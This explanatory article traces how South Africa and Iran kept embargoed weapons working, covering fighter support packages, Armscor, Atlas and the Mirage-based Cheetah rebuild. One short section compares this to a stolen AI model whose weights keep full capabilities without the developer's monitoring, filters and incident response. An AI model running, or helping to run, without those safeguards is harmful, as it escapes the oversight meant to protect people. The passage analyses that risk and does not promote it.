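# Embargoed states building their own maintenance and upgrade industries

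## What does a state lose when an arms embargo cuts it off from the maker?

An arms embargo bans the supply of weapons to a state. It often also covers spare parts, licences, training and technical help, which can matter more than new weapons to a state that already owns a modern air force. After delivering a complex weapon, the maker supports it with spare parts, technical data, repairs, fault warnings and upgrades. Without this support the weapon decays, at a pace that depends on how much of the support the state can replace. South Africa faced this problem under apartheid, the system of white minority rule that ended in 1994. Iran has faced it since the 1979 revolution overthrew the Shah, who had bought most of his combat aircraft from the United States. Both states built industries to repair and improve weapons that their makers no longer supported.

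### What the maker of a fighter supplies

The F-16, an American fighter in service since the late 1970s, needs extensive support after delivery. Major defence equipment made up only $37 million of the $686 million package Pakistan requested for its F-16s, according to GovCon Wire's *Lockheed to Serve as Principal Contractor for Pakistan’s Potential $686M F-16 Upgrade*. Ukraine's May 2025 request, worth $310.5 million, covered modifications, training, spare parts, repairs, ground equipment, software and technical documents, according to *Ukraine* (2025), the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's public notice of the proposed sale.

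Spare parts are the most familiar loss. The US military's supply catalogue has more than fifteen million entries, according to *Introduction to Security Cooperation* by DSCU, the Pentagon's school for officials who handle arms sales. A buyer normally receives an initial stock of parts meant to last 12 to 24 months, then orders replacements as it uses them. An embargo on a newly delivered fleet may therefore do little visible damage for a year or more.

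To work with the parts, mechanics need technical data, which includes drawings, repair manuals, software, and the readings that a healthy component should give on a test bench. Often one firm holds this data. The US government chose Northrop Grumman without competition to support the F-16's radars because the company designed them and owns their design documents, source code and modification history, according to Defence Blog's *Northrop Grumman gets $488M to keep F-16 radar flying worldwide*. Other support work is open to competition. Leidos, which did not build the F-16, won a competitive $987 million contract to provide foreign users with repairs, engineering help and solutions to parts shortages, according to AFCEA's *Air Force Awards Contract to Leidos for F-16 FMS Sustainment Support*. That contract also runs through the US government, so an American embargo would cut off both kinds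 of support.

Depot-level maintenance, the heaviest class of repair, takes place in a specialised plant rather than at the operating base. Much of it is overhaul, which means taking a machine or engine apart, inspecting it, replacing worn parts and returning it to service. Many buyers ship components to the United States for repair instead of building such a plant because, as DSCU notes, a small fleet seldom justifies the investment. If an embargo begins while a buyer's radar is in an American depot, the buyer may not get it back.

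An embargoed state can lose warnings about faults found in larger fleets elsewhere. In August 2014, after an inspection found cracking in one two-seat F-16D, the US Air Force checked all 157 of its F-16Ds and grounded 82 for cracks in a structural beam beside the cockpit. Foreign users with close ties to Washington hear of such findings. A state without those ties has to find the cracks itself, and its fleet may be too small to reveal a pattern before an aircraft breaks.

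Upgrades give existing equipment abilities it did not have when delivered, such as a better radar or the software to fire a new missile. Pakistan's package would extend the life of its F-16s and keep them compatible with American and partner forces through 2040. Without upgrades, an air force can fall behind its opponents even if it keeps every aircraft flying.

These kinds of support are poor substitutes for one another. DSCU lists what a local repair needs (facilities, test equipment, skilled people, manuals, parts and tools) and warns that lacking any one of them may make the repair impossible. DSCU, a school that trains people to sell support, also compares a new weapon without support to a "museum piece". The comparison is fair for a state that replaces none of the lost support, but too strong as a general rule. Iran was still flying American fighters decades after the break.

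### From base repair to original design

Researchers have described in several ways the steps by which a state takes over this work. Neuman's *Unraveling the Triad*, a study of the Shah's air force for the US State Department, called them an "escalator of development". The six steps are servicing and repair, overhaul, assembly under licence, making simple components under licence, co-production of whole weapons under licence, and original design. Ross (1981), in *Arms Production in Developing Countries*, treated repair as a preliminary and counted five stages of production after it. These include a stage missing from Neuman's list, in which a state copies or modifies foreign weapons before designing its own. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Global Arms Trade* (1991), a report for the US Congress, described much the same path from imports through licensed assembly to domestic design.

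All three accounts assume a supplier willing to sell licences. A state under embargo often has to make parts without a licence, and may have to upgrade old equipment because it cannot buy new. Adjusted for these conditions, the sequence is base repair, overhaul, making parts, licensed production, upgrade, and then original design.

**Base repair** means swapping faulty parts and doing small repairs in a workshop on the base. It requires mechanics, manuals and a stock of parts, and more complex aircraft need more mechanics. According to planning figures that Neuman reproduces, 18 F-5E fighters need 250 maintenance staff, 18 of the heavier F-4Es need 416, and 18 F-14s need 496, not counting depot staff. About a quarter of the people Iran needed for these aircraft required five to ten years of training and practice. Much of what they learn is tacit knowledge, which comes from doing the work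 and which drawings and manuals do not fully convey.

Overhaul also requires a plant, test rigs, people who can judge whether a worn part is safe to reuse, and enough work to keep the plant busy. Neuman knew of only two developing countries, Israel and Taiwan, that had their own aircraft depots at the end of the 1970s.

Making parts requires additional materials and manufacturing processes. Neuman lists castings, forgings, machining, plating, gears, bearings, plastics and electronics as requirements of an aerospace industry. That list makes it hard to believe an industry employee who told Neuman that producing components is relatively easy once a workforce can tear down and reassemble an aircraft. The employee's claim also depends on someone supplying the drawings. Without them, engineers must measure the old part, identify its alloy and heat treatment, and test the copy until they know how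 long it lasts.

**Licensed production** means making a foreign design with the owner's permission, drawings and usually its technicians. It adds a production line, with its tooling, inspection and suppliers, and needs a large order to pay for them. One industry spokesman told Neuman that even for the small F-5, a buyer had to order over 200 to lower the unit cost slightly. In 1973 Taiwan agreed to pay an extra $25 million to co-produce 250 F-5Es, and got about a tenth of the production work, mostly final assembly and flight tests. Under an embargo, only a state that holds an older licence or finds another foreign partner can take this step.

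Upgrading an aircraft requires engineers who understand why the original design works, since a new radar changes the aircraft's weight, balance, power supply, cooling and software. Ross identified copying and modification as the first stage that involves domestic research and development. Fitting an upgrade that someone else designed is much easier. By 1975 Iran's aircraft depot had added new wing slats to its F-4s and F-5Es, but American firms were still on hand to help.

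**Original design** also requires wind tunnels, laboratories and flight simulators, and it makes the state responsible for the whole machine. In 1975 planners at that depot, Iran Aircraft Industries, estimated that maintaining and overhauling the country's commercial aircraft would take 9,000 employees, 250 of them engineers. They wanted 39,000 employees and 3,250 engineers to support the air force without outside help and to design and build aircraft as well. The comparison is rough because the two fleets differ, but the need for engineers grows far faster than the total workforce. A state that designs its own aircraft may still depend on others. India designed the Marut fighter but powered it with British engines, which Ross classed as "dependent" research and production.

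A state does not have to go through the stages of building an arms industry in strict order. Neuman called the sequence predictable but not necessarily orderly, and Ross offered his as an ideal type to compare real cases against. A country can design its own rifles while it still sends jet engines abroad for repair. In *Dependent production and exports in the third tier*, Krause (2009) is pessimistic about how far such states get, arguing that they take up arms production to escape dependence but that their late start and limited means frustrate most of them.

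### Three measures of recovery

The operational rate is the share of a fleet that is fit to use at a given time. Of the three measures, it is the closest to what a commander cares about, but it is easy to inflate. An air force can remove wrecks from its inventory, fly less, or count an aircraft as fit when its radar doesn't work. It can also cannibalise aircraft, taking parts from one to keep another working, which keeps the rate up now but lowers it later. Accounts differ even in peacetime. One Pentagon official said that close to 90 per cent of Iran's F-5s and between 80 and 90 per cent of its F-4s were flyable before the revolution, while other informants told Neuman that maintenance of both types had deteriorated significantly by 1978.

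A second measure is the date on which a state first did a task without the maker. This gives a clear timeline, but a single success in a workshop does not show that a state can steadily produce reliable engines. "Without the maker" is also ambiguous. At the start of 1974, Iran sent all components of the J79, the F-4's engine, abroad for overhaul. By mid-1975 its depot reported that it could repair all of them in-house, but two years later about 650 of the depot's roughly 2,650 staff were still foreigners. The 1975 date therefore shows where the work took place but is weak evidence that Iranians could have done it alone.

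The third measure is the share of the work done at home. Béraud-Sudreau, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Arms-Production Capabilities in the Indo-Pacific Region*, built one of their indicators of self-reliance this way, dividing purchases of major arms into imports, licensed production and domestic production. A share by value can hide dependence on a single essential part. A fighter that is 95 per cent home-made cannot fly if the other 5 per cent is an engine part that nobody will sell. The share can also miss foreign help. In *South Africa* (1983), the CIA judged that the country's arms industry met most of the army's equipment needs but had relied on foreign technicians, equipment or technology at every stage of its development.

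The measures are more useful together. A high operational rate with a low home share suggests that the state is relying on old stocks or smuggled parts. An early first date with a poor operational rate suggests that a workshop can do the work, but not in the volume needed.

### How embargoes differ

South Africa had a long warning, starting in 1963, when the UN Security Council urged all states to stop selling it arms, ammunition, military vehicles and equipment for making weapons. Compliance was voluntary, and by 1970 the Council was complaining that spare parts still arrived from member states and that South African factories were making arms under licences some members had granted. That July, *Resolution 282 (1970)* called on states to withhold spare parts, revoke military licences and patents, forbid investment and technical assistance in arms manufacture, and end military training. The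 resolution covered almost every kind of support, but it was still voluntary. It passed by twelve votes to none, with abstentions from France, Britain and the United States, three of the states best able to supply what it covered.

The embargo became mandatory on 4 November 1977, when the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 418. It banned supplying South Africa with arms and spare parts, or granting it new licences to make or maintain weapons. It asked governments only to review existing licences with a view to ending them, which was a weaker demand than in the 1970 text. France cancelled its sale of corvettes and submarines at the last minute. According to the CIA, observers generally agreed at the time that the embargo came too late to affect South Africa's ground forces but could hurt it in high-technology fields such as aircraft. South Africa had used part of the fourteen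 years since 1963 to prepare.

Iran was cut off more quickly, and by one supplier. American technicians left during the revolution, taking their tacit knowledge with them, and the new government and its suppliers dropped much of the Shah's arms programme. After Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, President Carter stopped shipments of military spare parts within days. In April 1980 he banned almost all exports to Iran. The general trade ban ended when the hostages were released in January 1981, but the United States did not openly resume arms sales, and from 1983 it pressed other governments to stop selling weapons to Iran as well.

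No UN embargo applied to Iran in those years, so it could legally buy from anyone willing to sell, but few countries outside the United States held parts or data for its aircraft. South Africa was in nearly the opposite position after 1977. The ban on it was legally universal, but it had bought from several countries and had had years to collect licences. An embargo's severity therefore depends only partly on its wording, and may depend as much on how many makers the state relied on and how much notice it had.

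### When the stolen item is an AI model

The theft of an AI model could cause a similar loss of support. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they are enough to run it with suitable software and computers. A government that stole them would lack the developer's continuing safety support, which includes safety training, testing, monitoring, filters and incident response. The weights would keep the effects of past training, but the thief would not get the monitoring systems or the people who investigate incidents. Weights do not wear out as engines do, so a stolen model need not become less dangerous with time, as an air force without support usually does. The thief could use the model's full abilities from the first day, whether or not anyone had rebuilt the protections around it. How long the model ran without adequate safeguards would therefore depend on how quickly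 the thief could replace the lost support. That could be perhaps weeks if the work is easy to redo, or the model's whole useful life if it takes as long as learning to overhaul a jet engine.

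## How did South Africa build a repair and upgrade industry?

South Africa began acquiring the means to make weapons before any embargo existed. During the Second World War, 12,000 people made munitions in six South African factories, according to Simpson's *The Politics and Economics of the Armaments Industry in South Africa* (1989). Most of the plants closed or switched to civilian work when the war ended. In 1960 the country still made few weapons and relied heavily on imports, mainly from Britain. After police massacred protesters at Sharpeville in March 1960, the government banned the main black opposition movements, and South Africa left the Commonwealth in 1961. Foreign governments began to refuse it arms, and its own government expected a complete embargo to follow.

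### Licences, boards and Armscor

South African firms started by buying foreign designs. In 1961 alone they obtained at least 127 licences from Western companies to make military equipment, according to the CIA's *South Africa's Defense Industry* (1989). Simpson gives a total of 120 by 1965. These figures can't both be right, but both sources date the rush to the early 1960s, when most Western governments still allowed such deals.

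In the early 1960s, South African firms began assembling the Eland armoured car, a French Panhard design, under licence with imported machinery and components. By 1979 they were making every part at home, according to press reports that the CIA cited in 1983. The change took about fifteen years, and French firms were free to help for most of that time.

The state's role grew more slowly. The government had an advisory board on arms resources from 1949 and a munitions board from 1951, which led to a rifle factory in 1953. In 1964, soon after Britain accepted the voluntary UN embargo, a new law created the Armaments Production Board to control the manufacture, purchase and supply of weapons. By the mid-1960s, nearly 1,000 private firms had some part in arms production, according to *The making of arms in South Africa* (Dunne, 2006). In 1967 the defence minister, P. W. Botha, toured arms factories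 in Portugal and France in search of a model. He chose the French one, which tied state and private firms closely together.

The result was Armscor, a state corporation that took over the government's arms factories and could buy or build more. It probably dates from 1968, when Parliament passed the law that set it up. The CIA's papers of 1983 and 1990 also give that year, though the agency's 1989 paper gives 1967. Armscor started with two plants, one for guns and one for ammunition, and acquired the country's aircraft maker, Atlas, in 1969. A separate board continued to buy what Armscor could not make. In 1977, the government merged the two bodies under the Armscor name.

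### Atlas Aircraft

France and Italy helped South Africa design and organise an aircraft factory. In 1964 the Atlas Aircraft Corporation bought a licence from the Italian firm Aermacchi to build a two-seat jet trainer, which it called the Impala. Production began in 1966 at a plant beside Johannesburg's main airport. The air force acquired 151 of these trainers, according to saairforce.co.za's *Impala Mk I*. About 16 came from Italy, complete or as kits, and Atlas built the rest.

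Atlas had been building the trainer for eight years when it started on the single-seat attack version, but it went back to kits for the first aircraft. It assembled seven sets of Italian components in 1974 and 15 more the next year, then built another 78 aircraft under licence, according to saairforce.co.za's *Impala Mk II*. Atlas may have had to learn new skills even for a variant of a familiar aircraft, though the air force may simply have wanted the first ones quickly. Atlas eventually made nearly all of both versions in South Africa, according to the CIA.

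The Mirage programme was more ambitious but involved less local manufacturing. Under a $480 million agreement of 1971, France sold South Africa 15 Mirage III fighters and the right to assemble 48 of the newer Mirage F1. Atlas began assembling the F1s from imported parts in 1974, with French technicians supervising, and finished in 1977, the year of the mandatory embargo. Workers who assemble an aircraft learn how it fits together and how to test it, which is much of what an overhaul plant needs, but they do not learn how to make the parts.

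How well Atlas kept the air force flying is harder to establish. In *Reflecting on the Rise and Decline of the South African Defence Industry*, Gopaul, van der Lingen and Oosthuizen cite the size and variety of the 1985 fleet, when 27 squadrons and six training units flew about twenty types of aircraft, as evidence of the supporting industry's ability. They repeat a claim that very few companies could have managed such a mixture without the manufacturers' support. The claim is plausible, but the fleet's size and variety don't show what share of the aircraft were fit to fly. In 1983 the CIA found that South Africa still depended on foreign technology, components and spare parts for nearly all of its aircraft.

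### Why the embargo of 1977 came late

When the arms embargo became mandatory in 1977, South Africa already had an advanced steel industry, car assembly plants dating from the 1930s, and explosives factories that had supplied its mines for decades. The resolution did not cancel its existing licences to build foreign weapon designs, so Armscor and its contractors kept building them without the owners' help.

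The government had also made large purchases of foreign weapons before the embargo. Military spending rose from just under 2.5 per cent of national output in 1972 to 5.3 per cent in 1977, according to Dunne, Lamb and Nikolaidou (2019), in *The Development of South Africa's Arms Industry*. They attribute the rise partly to these purchases and partly to the wars in Angola and Mozambique.

In January 1990 the CIA judged that the stocks South Africa's forces held in 1977 had given the country 10 to 15 years to develop replacements before its existing weapons became obsolete. That period would end between 1987 and 1992, so the estimate largely described years that had already passed. How long the weapons remained adequate also depended on what aircraft the neighbouring countries were flying. In July 1988, less than eleven years into the embargo, Angolan MiG-21s reached a dam in southern Angola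 undetected and killed South African soldiers there.

Lenient suppliers also helped. France stopped selling fighters and helicopters to South Africa in 1978 but continued to honour its contracts for spare parts. The South African air force therefore did not lose all support for its Mirages at once, whereas Iran's air force abruptly lost nearly all support for its American fighters about a year later.

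Despite earlier preparations, South African troops who went into Angola in 1975 used up ammunition faster than the factories could replace it, and the government had to buy more in Europe. In 1983 the CIA still thought the industry was too small to sustain a long conventional war.

### Armscor and its contractors

South Africa's arms output, in constant 1985 prices, rose from 26 million rand in 1961 to 184 million in 1970, 1,705 million in 1980 and 2,056 million in 1989, according to the economists Batchelor and Willett. It grew by about 25 per cent a year for two decades, then by about 2 per cent a year in the 1980s. The exact pace is uncertain. Dunne and colleagues report that spending on domestically made weapons rose six-fold in the 1970s before adjusting for inflation, which is hard to reconcile with a nine-fold rise in output after adjusting for it.

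The slowdown came because the army had most of the vehicles and guns it wanted, which left factories that the state had built at great expense short of work. Armscor turned to exports in 1982 to keep them busy. Outsiders did not know how well this worked. The CIA's 1989 paper put 1987 arms exports at nearly $1 billion, but a year later the agency accepted an Armscor spokesman's figure of about $225 million.

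From 1975, Armscor and a special account for buying weapons together took 60 to 70 per cent of the defence budget on average. This money also paid for purchases abroad, so the share overstates what South Africa spent on its own industry. Armscor said that its staff had doubled from 12,000 to 24,000 in the ten years to 1982. Estimates of its staff in the late 1980s range from nearly 20,000 in the CIA's 1989 paper to over 30,000 in Dunne's history. Simpson gives 23,000, down from 29,000 in 1984, which would fit the shortage of work. The CIA estimated that more than 450 contractors and subcontractors employed another 100,000 people.

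Armscor was both the military's buyer and one of its largest suppliers, or as Dunne puts it, "both player and referee". The defence force drew up its requirements, and Armscor turned them into technical specifications, then either contracted the work out or gave it to one of its own companies. The policy was not to duplicate factories the private sector already had. The state built new plants for weapons that the government classed as strategic or that no firm could make at a profit. Armscor's subsidiaries therefore handled aircraft, missiles, propellants, guns and ammunition, while private firms built armoured vehicles, ships, radios and electronics.

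Estimates differ on how much of South Africa's arms production was private. The CIA reported in 1989 that private firms produced 75 per cent of the country's armaments and that Armscor kept the most advanced parts of each system for itself. Dunne and colleagues say that Armscor's subsidiaries held nearly 70 per cent of the domestic market in the 1980s. Armscor did most of the final assembly of major systems, so both figures could be true if much of the value of its products came from subcontractors.

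The arrangement also helped South Africa under the embargo because several of the contractors were local branches of foreign companies, including Siemens, Plessey and Marconi. Simpson argues that Armscor's technological independence depended largely on such private firms, which gave it access to the technology of American and European multinationals.

Skilled people were the scarcest resource. Only 9 per cent of South Africa's workforce was skilled, according to government figures in the CIA's 1989 paper, against an average of 33 per cent in other industrialised countries. Differences in how countries define skill are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Apartheid, the policy that brought on the embargo, also caused much of the skills shortage, because the state gave black South Africans, most of the population, an inferior education. The government had traditionally relied on immigrants to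 make up the shortage, but in times of racial conflict more engineers and technicians left than arrived.

Armscor relied on foreign technicians at first, then tried to train its own. In 1981 it had about 6,000 trainees and apprentices, equal to roughly a quarter of its staff. It also drew skilled people away from the rest of the economy. Gopaul and colleagues report that more than a tenth of the country's research scientists and engineers worked for Armscor itself. Even so, according to the CIA's 1989 paper, Armscor officials named a shortage of trained engineers as one of their biggest problems.

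### Close to self-sufficient on land, dependent in the air and at sea

The CIA's 1990 count of South African weapons shows how differently the three services fared after 1977.

| Weapons in service | 1975 | 1985 | 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 141 | 250 | 250 |
| Eland and Ratel armoured vehicles | 1,000 | 3,100 | 3,100 |
| Mirage fighters, including rebuilt ones | 56 | 83 | 77 |
| Impala light attack jets | 160 | 122 | 124 |
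| Destroyers and frigates | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Missile-armed patrol boats | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The army expanded under the embargo, mostly with vehicles made or rebuilt at home. South Africa was almost self-sufficient in small arms and ammunition. Its Ratel infantry vehicle entered service in 1976 after about four years of development, and by 1983 the factory was making 100 to 150 a year. Armscor fitted the army's tanks, British Centurions from the 1950s, with new engines, transmissions, guns and fire-control systems, reportedly with Israeli help. The tanks fought well in Angola, although they burned a lot of fuel and needed new tracks about every 500 kilometres.

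The air force mostly flew aircraft it had bought or assembled by 1977. In 1989 the only aircraft that South Africa made completely was the Kudu, a light transport based on an Italian design. Atlas was rebuilding old Mirage IIIs as the Cheetah, which improved the fleet but did not enlarge it. The country still relied on foreign suppliers for engines, radars and most helicopter parts.

The navy lost the most. South African shipyards had done mainly repair work until the early 1960s, and Britain and France had supplied the warships. From about 1977 a yard in Durban built missile-armed patrol boats under an Israeli licence, launching the sixth in 1986. That year it also launched the *Drakensberg*, a supply ship of 12,500 tons, with components made entirely in South Africa. Yet the country never replaced its destroyers and frigates. France had handed over blueprints for corvettes before it cancelled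 the sale in 1977. In 1983 the programme was still only a plan, and the CIA thought it at least a decade from completion, because no South African yard had the equipment to build a modern submarine or a large warship. The navy was also short of money.

Civilian industry probably explains much of the difference. A country that makes trucks, steel, diesel engines and mining explosives already has most of what it needs to make armoured vehicles and shells. South Africa had no comparable civilian industries for jet engines, radar or submarine hulls, and its forces were too small to justify creating them. Replacing every tank in the army would have taken only about 250 tanks. The country's manufacturers produced $13 billion of goods in 1986, less than half as much as South Korea's and about a seventh as much as Italy's.

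### How self-sufficient was it?

The government's 1982 defence white paper listed the fields in which the arms industry had become self-sufficient, including artillery, short-range missiles, armoured vehicles, tactical radios, mines, small arms and ammunition. The list omitted aircraft, warships, radars and electronic warfare equipment. The CIA reviewed the list in 1983 and thought it accurate with a few exceptions, but added that the industry was at its best when it "modifies, copies, or repairs existing equipment".

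An embargoed state with a large stock of foreign weapons needs repairs, copied parts and modifications more urgently than new designs. The embargo cut South Africa off from this support, and its own industry provided it well, at least on land. The industry fell short when the forces needed something that nobody in the country had made before.

Armscor's supporters made bolder claims as the decade went on. By 1988 the Economist Intelligence Unit reported that Armscor imported only 5 per cent of its requirements, against 70 per cent before the embargo. Simpson quotes this figure along with an estimate that about 15 per cent of the defence budget went on imported material, and warns that it is hard to tell fact from propaganda without official figures. Even if accurate, the 5 per cent figure would cover only imported goods, not foreign designs and engineers. The G-5, a long-range howitzer that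 Armscor advertised as proof of its independence, came from a design by Space Research Corporation, a North American company that also supplied gun barrels, shells and technicians in breach of the embargo.

Critics sometimes overstated their case too. In 1983 the CIA described the Ratel as a South African design. By 1989 the agency saw a "striking resemblance" to a Belgian vehicle, while Richard Leonard, a critic whom Simpson cites, implied that the Ratel was a copy of a French one. Armoured vehicles built for the same job tend to look alike, and resembling two different foreign models is poor evidence that the Ratel was copied from either.

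The CIA's view of South Africa's arms industry became more favourable within a year. In a March 1989 paper, it concluded that the country could not produce larger and more sophisticated weapons without substantial foreign help. In a January 1990 paper, it said South Africa had designed and built several new systems at home, though with foreign technologies and components, and it expected a new fighter, among other weapons, in the 1990s. The government later cancelled the fighter, so the 1989 paper was more accurate on aircraft.

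### What happened when the threat and the embargo ended

The industry began to shrink in 1989, five years before the embargo ended. South Africa withdrew its forces from Angola and Namibia that year, the Cold War was ending, and the country was entering its worst recession since the 1930s. Between the 1989 and 1997 financial years, the defence budget fell by more than half in real terms and its weapons spending by more than 80 per cent, according to Dunne and colleagues. Gopaul and colleagues report that arms production fell by just over 40 per cent between 1989 and 1996, and that the industry lost more than 55,000 of its roughly 130,000 jobs.

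In 1992 the government split Armscor. Armscor remained responsible for procurement, and a new state company, Denel, took over most of the factories and research facilities, with more than 15,500 staff. Batchelor and Willett found that the government made no attempt between 1989 and 1994 to help arms firms or their workers move into other industries. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute that published their study, says in its summary that significant skills and technologies "have been lost or wasted" as a result.

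The UN lifted the embargo in May 1994, allowing South Africa to buy arms openly again. In 1999 it ordered 28 fighters from Sweden, 24 jet trainers from Britain, 30 light helicopters from Italy, and four corvettes and three submarines from Germany, for about 30 billion rand. Most of the money went on fighters and warships, which the home industry had never managed to build. The navy got its corvettes more than twenty years after France cancelled the first order. Dunne reads the purchase as an open admission that South Africa could no longer afford to keep its own complete arms industry.

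The foreign suppliers promised in return to place work with South African firms, which kept some of them in business as makers of parts and specialised equipment. Exports grew but depended heavily on a few customers. The United States took about 40 per cent by value between 2007 and 2012, and almost nothing from 2013. The industry shrank from around 130,000 employees in 3,000 companies in 1990 to around 15,000 in 120 companies by about 2017. In constant prices, its sales to South Africa's own forces fell from 26.2 billion to 7 billion rand, and research funding fell from 6.1 billion to 850 million. The government strategy document that gives these figures still described the core capabilities as intact. Gopaul and colleagues are gloomier, and note that the defence industry strategy approved in 2020 describes the sector as close to collapse.

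Denel itself has declined steeply. Its staff fell from 15,572 in 1992 to 11,090 in 2000, and by 2017 it had fewer than 5,000 in its main divisions. In the 2017 financial year it lost 1.7 billion rand and struggled to pay salaries. Its finances have improved lately, with revenue rising by 15.8 per cent to about 1.47 billion rand in the 2025 financial year, according to *Denel records 15.8% increase in revenue* (2026), a report from the government's news agency, SAnews. But that is less than a fifth of the roughly 8 billion rand that Denel's divisions reported between them nine years earlier, even before allowing for inflation. Denel has also acknowledged losing engineers, technologists, scientists and technicians, Mabena reported in October in *Denel's skills exodus threatens SA's defence independence* (2026). It would need people with those skills to carry out the more than 30 billion rand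 of possible business it says it has.

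## What did the Atlas Cheetah programme achieve?

The Cheetah was a French Mirage III fighter that South Africa's state aircraft company, Atlas, rebuilt with a refurbished airframe, a modified wing and mostly Israeli electronics. The first entered service in 1986 and the last retired in 2008. The programme gave the air force modern radars and weapons that it could not have bought openly. But the Cheetah's engines were too weak for it to match the newest Soviet fighters in Angola, and the best version arrived after the war there ended.

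### Why the air force rebuilt its older fighters first

In the 1980s the Soviet Union supplied Angola with MiG-23s, which outclassed South Africa's fighters. Some of the MiGs flew reconnaissance over northern Namibia too high and fast for South African pilots to intercept, according to Bayou Renaissance Man (2011), in *Weekend Wings #39*. The blogger knew the industry from inside, having worked on part of another South African fighter project, but he was writing some twenty years later and relied partly on unnamed contacts.

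The South African air force gave Atlas its Mirage IIIs to upgrade because it could not spare the Mirage F1, its best fighter and the natural one to improve. It had only about forty F1s ready for combat. While those were at the factory, only the Mirage IIIs could have taken their place, and they dated from the 1960s and had a shorter range, weaker engines and outdated combat systems. The original plan was to rebuild 32 Mirage IIIs and turn to the F1s later, according to Bayou Renaissance Man (2011), in *Weekend Wings #41*.

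Another advantage of the older aircraft was that Israel had already worked out how to improve it. France had refused to deliver 50 Mirages that Israel ordered before the 1967 war, so Israel obtained stolen plans of the Mirage III from an engineer in Switzerland. Its state aircraft company, Israel Aircraft Industries (IAI), first produced a near copy and then the Kfir, which had Israeli electronics and an American engine. South Africa could adapt a modification that another embargoed state had tested, which was much safer than inventing its own.

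### How the rebuild worked

Work on the first aircraft, a two-seat Mirage III, began in April 1983, according to saairforce.co.za's *Cheetah D*. Repeated loads open small cracks in a fighter's metal structure, which limits its life. Engineers stripped the aircraft completely and replaced the parts most exposed to fatigue and stress, including the main spar, the beam that carries the load of the wing. They aimed to return the airframe to "zero hours", as if it had never flown.

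South Africa announced that it had reconstructed about half of each aircraft, and later accounts repeat the figure but define it differently. Flight International's *Cheetah* describes it as half of the original airframe, and saairforce.co.za as half of the components. Half of the components by number could be a much smaller share of the structure by weight. The figure probably comes from Atlas or the government in every case, so the repetition adds little to its credibility.

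Engineers next changed the aircraft's shape. The Mirage III has a triangular wing, which works well at high speed but loses a lot of energy in tight turns and needs a steep nose-up angle when flying slowly. To improve control at low speeds and steep angles, they added canards, small fixed wings above the engine's air intakes. They also gave the main wing a drooped front edge with a notch called a dog-tooth, and put thin fins called strakes on the nose. The canards on the first two versions were smaller than the Kfir's, reportedly because it was too hard to strengthen the fuselage around the intakes for larger ones.

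A fixed probe beside the cockpit or above the right-hand intake, depending on the version, let the Cheetah refuel from a tanker in flight. This was valuable for a short-ranged aircraft when the fighting was far from its main bases. Two extra attachment points under the intakes brought the total for weapons and fuel tanks to seven.

Most of the new electronics went into a longer nose. The single-seat Cheetah E received a light Israeli radar, the Elta EL/M-2001, in place of the old French Cyrano, according to saairforce.co.za's *Cheetah E*. This simple radar could track air and ground targets but could not guide long-range missiles. An Israeli head-up display projected flight and aiming information in front of the pilot's eyes. A South African helmet sight let the pilot aim a missile by looking at the target.

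The aircraft also gained sensors that warned the pilot of hostile radars and approaching missiles, jammers that interfered with those radars, and dispensers under the tail that released flares and strips of metal as decoys. A Mirage III without these systems would have been in serious danger over southern Angola, where the Soviet Union had helped to build a dense network of radars and anti-aircraft missiles.

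### The three versions

Atlas delivered the Cheetah in three main versions. The production figures below come from Bayou Renaissance Man, and the service dates come from saairforce.co.za, whose histories include *Cheetah C*.

| Version | Built | Engine | In service | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah D | 16 | Atar 9C in most at first, later Atar 9K-50 | 1986–2008 | Two-seat trainer and strike aircraft |
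| Cheetah E | 16 | Atar 9C | 1987 or 1988–1992 | Single-seat interim interceptor |
| Cheetah C | 38 | Atar 9K-50 | 1993–2008 | Single-seat fighter for air combat and ground attack |

One experimental reconnaissance aircraft, the Cheetah R, brings the total to 71. African Aerospace's *Cheetah purrfect for US private air force* gives "around 70" conversions, although some press reports give 60. In March 1989 the CIA counted about 20 Cheetahs in service. It expected a squadron of 24 and at least ten more aircraft for training, close to the 32 originally planned. Atlas had delivered all the Ds and Es by 1991, eight years after work on the first aircraft began.

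The two-seat D came first, probably because the air force could spare its two-seat Mirages most easily. A training school was already flying it when President P. W. Botha unveiled the Cheetah in July 1986, and the air force declared it operational the next year. Bayou Renaissance Man suggests, without citing a document, that the D was probably also meant to carry South Africa's six nuclear weapons, since the British-built Buccaneers assigned to that task were worn out.

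Sources disagree about the engine of the single-seat Cheetah E. Airforce Technology's *Cheetah multirole fighter aircraft* lists the stronger 9K-50 for all three versions. The data table on saairforce.co.za also lists the 9K-50 for the E, but the site's history of the E says the aircraft kept the weaker 9C. The 9C is more likely, because Bayou Renaissance Man also names it and explains that South Africa could not make the stronger engine economically.

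The C was a much more thorough upgrade. It had a new nose, undercarriage and windscreen, better electronic warfare equipment, and a radar that could detect aircraft at long range. The radar was probably the Elta EL/M-2032, another Israeli design. The air force kept many details secret even after apartheid ended, and well-informed accounts still conflict. saairforce.co.za reports that the C had a datalink, a radio system for sharing target information, but Bayou Renaissance Man says that no Cheetah had one.

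### Underpowered against the MiG-23

In 1989 the CIA compared the Cheetah with the MiG-23 by weight and engine thrust. Dividing thrust by weight gives a rough measure of how well an aircraft can accelerate, climb and regain speed after a turn:

- Cheetah with the Atar 9C: 13,670 ÷ 30,000 pounds = 0.46
- Cheetah with the Atar 9K-50: 15,900 ÷ 30,000 pounds = 0.53
- MiG-23: 27,500 ÷ 35,000 pounds = 0.79

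The MiG had 72 per cent more thrust for its weight than a Cheetah with the weaker engine, and 48 per cent more than one with the stronger engine. To match the MiG's ratio, a 30,000-pound Cheetah would have needed about 23,600 pounds of thrust, far more than any version of the Atar that South Africa had could produce.

These ratios are approximate, since an aircraft gets lighter as it burns fuel and releases weapons. The CIA's weight for the Cheetah is almost exactly the maximum take-off weight that saairforce.co.za gives for the two-seat D, so a Cheetah in combat would have had a better ratio. The comparison is unfair to the Cheetah if the CIA did not also use a full load for the MiG, but the gap is too wide for this to explain all of it. The later C could take off at up to 35,715 pounds, and at that weight even the stronger engine gave a ratio of only 0.45.

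The CIA acknowledged that speed is not always critical in air combat, but it reported that after several hard turns, South African aircraft could not get into position to fire their missiles. Angolan and Cuban pilots also had missiles they could launch from any direction, and one of these badly damaged a South African Mirage F1 in early 1988.

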